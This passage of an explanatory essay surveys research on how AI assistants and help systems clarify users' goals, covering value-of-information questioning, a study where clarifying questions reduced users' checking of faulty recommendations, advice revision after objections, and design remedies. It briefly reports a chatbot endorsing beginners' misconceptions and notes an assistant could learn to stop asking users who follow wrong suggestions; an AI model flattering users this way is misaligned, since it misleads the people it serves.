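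The calculation assumes that users can say what they want and that the choices include it. Someone who doesn't know whether their problem lies in the chart or the data may pick an answer at random. The question "colours or borders?" would mislead the June user as surely as a bad tip. A "something else" option reduces this risk.

### An assistant that calculates whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that uses this kind of reasoning. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, works out how each answer would change its best action, and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and answer the question. It asks a question only if doing so still scores better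 than acting at once.

Many earlier systems instead ask the question that would reduce their uncertainty most. That can lead to useless questions. For example, it may be very uncertain whether the chart user wants red or blue bars, but the instructions are the same either way.

In tests of household planning with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of the users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, even though it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored around six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Models that relied on general reasoning asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer, so more reasoning doesn't by itself lead an assistant to check what the user wants.

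REVOIR often answered without asking a question first when users could correct the answer afterwards with little effort. This makes sense if users know what they want and object to anything else, as the simulated users did. An assistant that relies on correction will ask too few questions of people like the Excel subjects, who often tried out a wrong suggestion instead of objecting to it.

### How people respond to being asked

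People may check an assistant's work less after it has asked them a question. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. In two of the three decisions, the recommendation broke one of the requirements shown on everyone's screen.

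In the smart-lock task, for instance, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. If they said yes, it would recommend a lock they could install, but one that would take two weeks to arrive when the requirements allowed only one week.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
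| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for changes to suit their preferences | 19% | 11% |

With the questions, people felt better understood, were more satisfied and requested fewer changes. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty recommendations as for correct ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept recommendations in general, but no better at telling which were sound.

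People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more faulty recommendations, mostly when the fault lay in a topic it had asked about. In those cases, they accepted the recommendation 60% of the time and named the fault in a follow-up request 23% of the time. When the fault lay elsewhere, the figures were 43% and 37%, close to those for people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt a topic was settled once they had discussed it and seen their answer reflected in the advice. The advice also fitted their preferences better on those topics, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

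These users seem to have made the same kind of mistake as the Excel experts, but about the assistant. The assistant had understood the preference it asked about, but that was no evidence that it had respected the deadline. A help system that asks "New figures or new colours?" could likewise get the right answer and still give instructions for the wrong chart.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants do extra checks on the parts of an answer they have asked about, since users are likely to check those parts less. They also suggest showing which requirements the assistant has checked, but they didn't test either idea.

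### Treating an objection as evidence

When a user rejects advice, a system can explain it again or consider that the advice was wrong. *A Computational Model Of Recognizing and Revising Inappropriate Advice* (Pautler and Quilici, 1998) says that most earlier advice programs assumed the user had misunderstood. They changed their explanations but kept the same recommendation.

In Pautler and Quilici's example, a user asks how best to remove a file in UNIX. The program recommends a version of the remove command that asks for confirmation. The user doesn't want to answer questions, so the program suggests moving the file to a temporary folder, where the user could recover it. When the user explains that the file has to leave the machine, the program recommends moving it to a floppy disk.

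The program chooses a command by scoring each one against the user's likely goals. It multiplies the importance of each goal by how well the command serves it, then adds up the results. At first, it assigns an importance of 10 to preventing accidental deletion, 8 to being able to recover the file, and 0 to avoiding questions. The confirming command rates 9 for the first goal and −1 for the second, so it scores 82, while the temporary folder rates 0 and 9 and scores 72.

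The user's objection shows that avoiding questions matters after all. If the importance of this goal rises to 5 (an invented figure), the confirming command loses 50 points because it asks a question, and the folder gains 50 because it doesn't. The command now scores 32 and the folder 122. The floppy disk does about as well as the folder on these goals, but the program also counts the trouble of finding a disk against it.

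This should break the third link, because the program infers the user's goals from what they have said, not from whether they followed its advice. It works only if the user objects. If the chart user tries new colours without complaint, the program has no reason to revise its guess, so a help system would also need an easy way for users to say "that's not what I'm trying to do".

A system shouldn't accept every objection. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, beginners got worse results with the chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions. Users are usually the best authority on what they want, but not on how the software works, so a system should give more weight to an objection about the user's goal than to one about whether a command exists.

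### Thinking before seeing the advice

Some designs make people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that these designs can reduce over-reliance on AI in decision-making. Zheng and colleagues, summarising this research, note that people also tend to rate such designs less favourably.

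A stuck spreadsheet user may not have an answer, but can often describe the result they want. Before displaying a tip, a help system could ask them to finish the sentence "When I'm done, the chart will show..." A user who had just written "June's sales" would probably notice sooner that a tip about colours didn't fit, and the system could use the same words to choose a better tip. This is an untested extension of the research on decisions, and finishing a sentence before every small tip would be tiresome.

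### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Burden | Users it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional advice | The experts' experience, but no direct test | A few extra words | Those who know what result they want |
| Expressing doubt | Higher accuracy on medical questions (Kim and colleagues) | Some doubt about good advice, and less wish to use the system | Those who can check the answer elsewhere |
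| Small steps | More sense of control, but no clear gain in speed or success (Kazemitabaar and colleagues) | More reading and more pauses | Those who want to learn the program |
| Clarifying questions | Better fit and satisfaction, but less checking (Zheng and colleagues) | An interruption each time | Those who can describe their goal |
| Revising after an objection | A worked model (Pautler and Quilici) | The user has to notice the problem and say so | Those confident enough to disagree |
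| Thinking first | Less over-reliance in decisions (Buçinca and colleagues) | Effort, and lower ratings from users | Those making decisions where a mistake is costly |

Conditional wording has the weakest experimental support, but it also burdens users the least. It interrupts no more than an ordinary tip, and a user whose goal was guessed correctly loses only a second or two. Questions make more sense when the likely goals call for very different help and a wrong start would be slow to undo. When two goals begin with the same steps, the system can give those steps first and ask which goal the user has when the next steps differ.

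People also differ in how much they want an assistant to consult them. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated users, then let it adapt its timing, independence and style to each real user's feedback. The 34 people who tried it reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort over several sessions. But such feedback could also teach an assistant to stop asking questions of someone who finds them annoying and follows wrong suggestions without complaint. Conditional wording would still give that person a chance to catch a wrong guess.

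The same wording could help with agents that carry out tasks themselves. A request to approve "Update the chart" gives the user little to check. If the user wanted June's sales added, a request to approve "Change the bar colours, leaving the figures as they are" would show them, before the agent did anything, that it had misunderstood.
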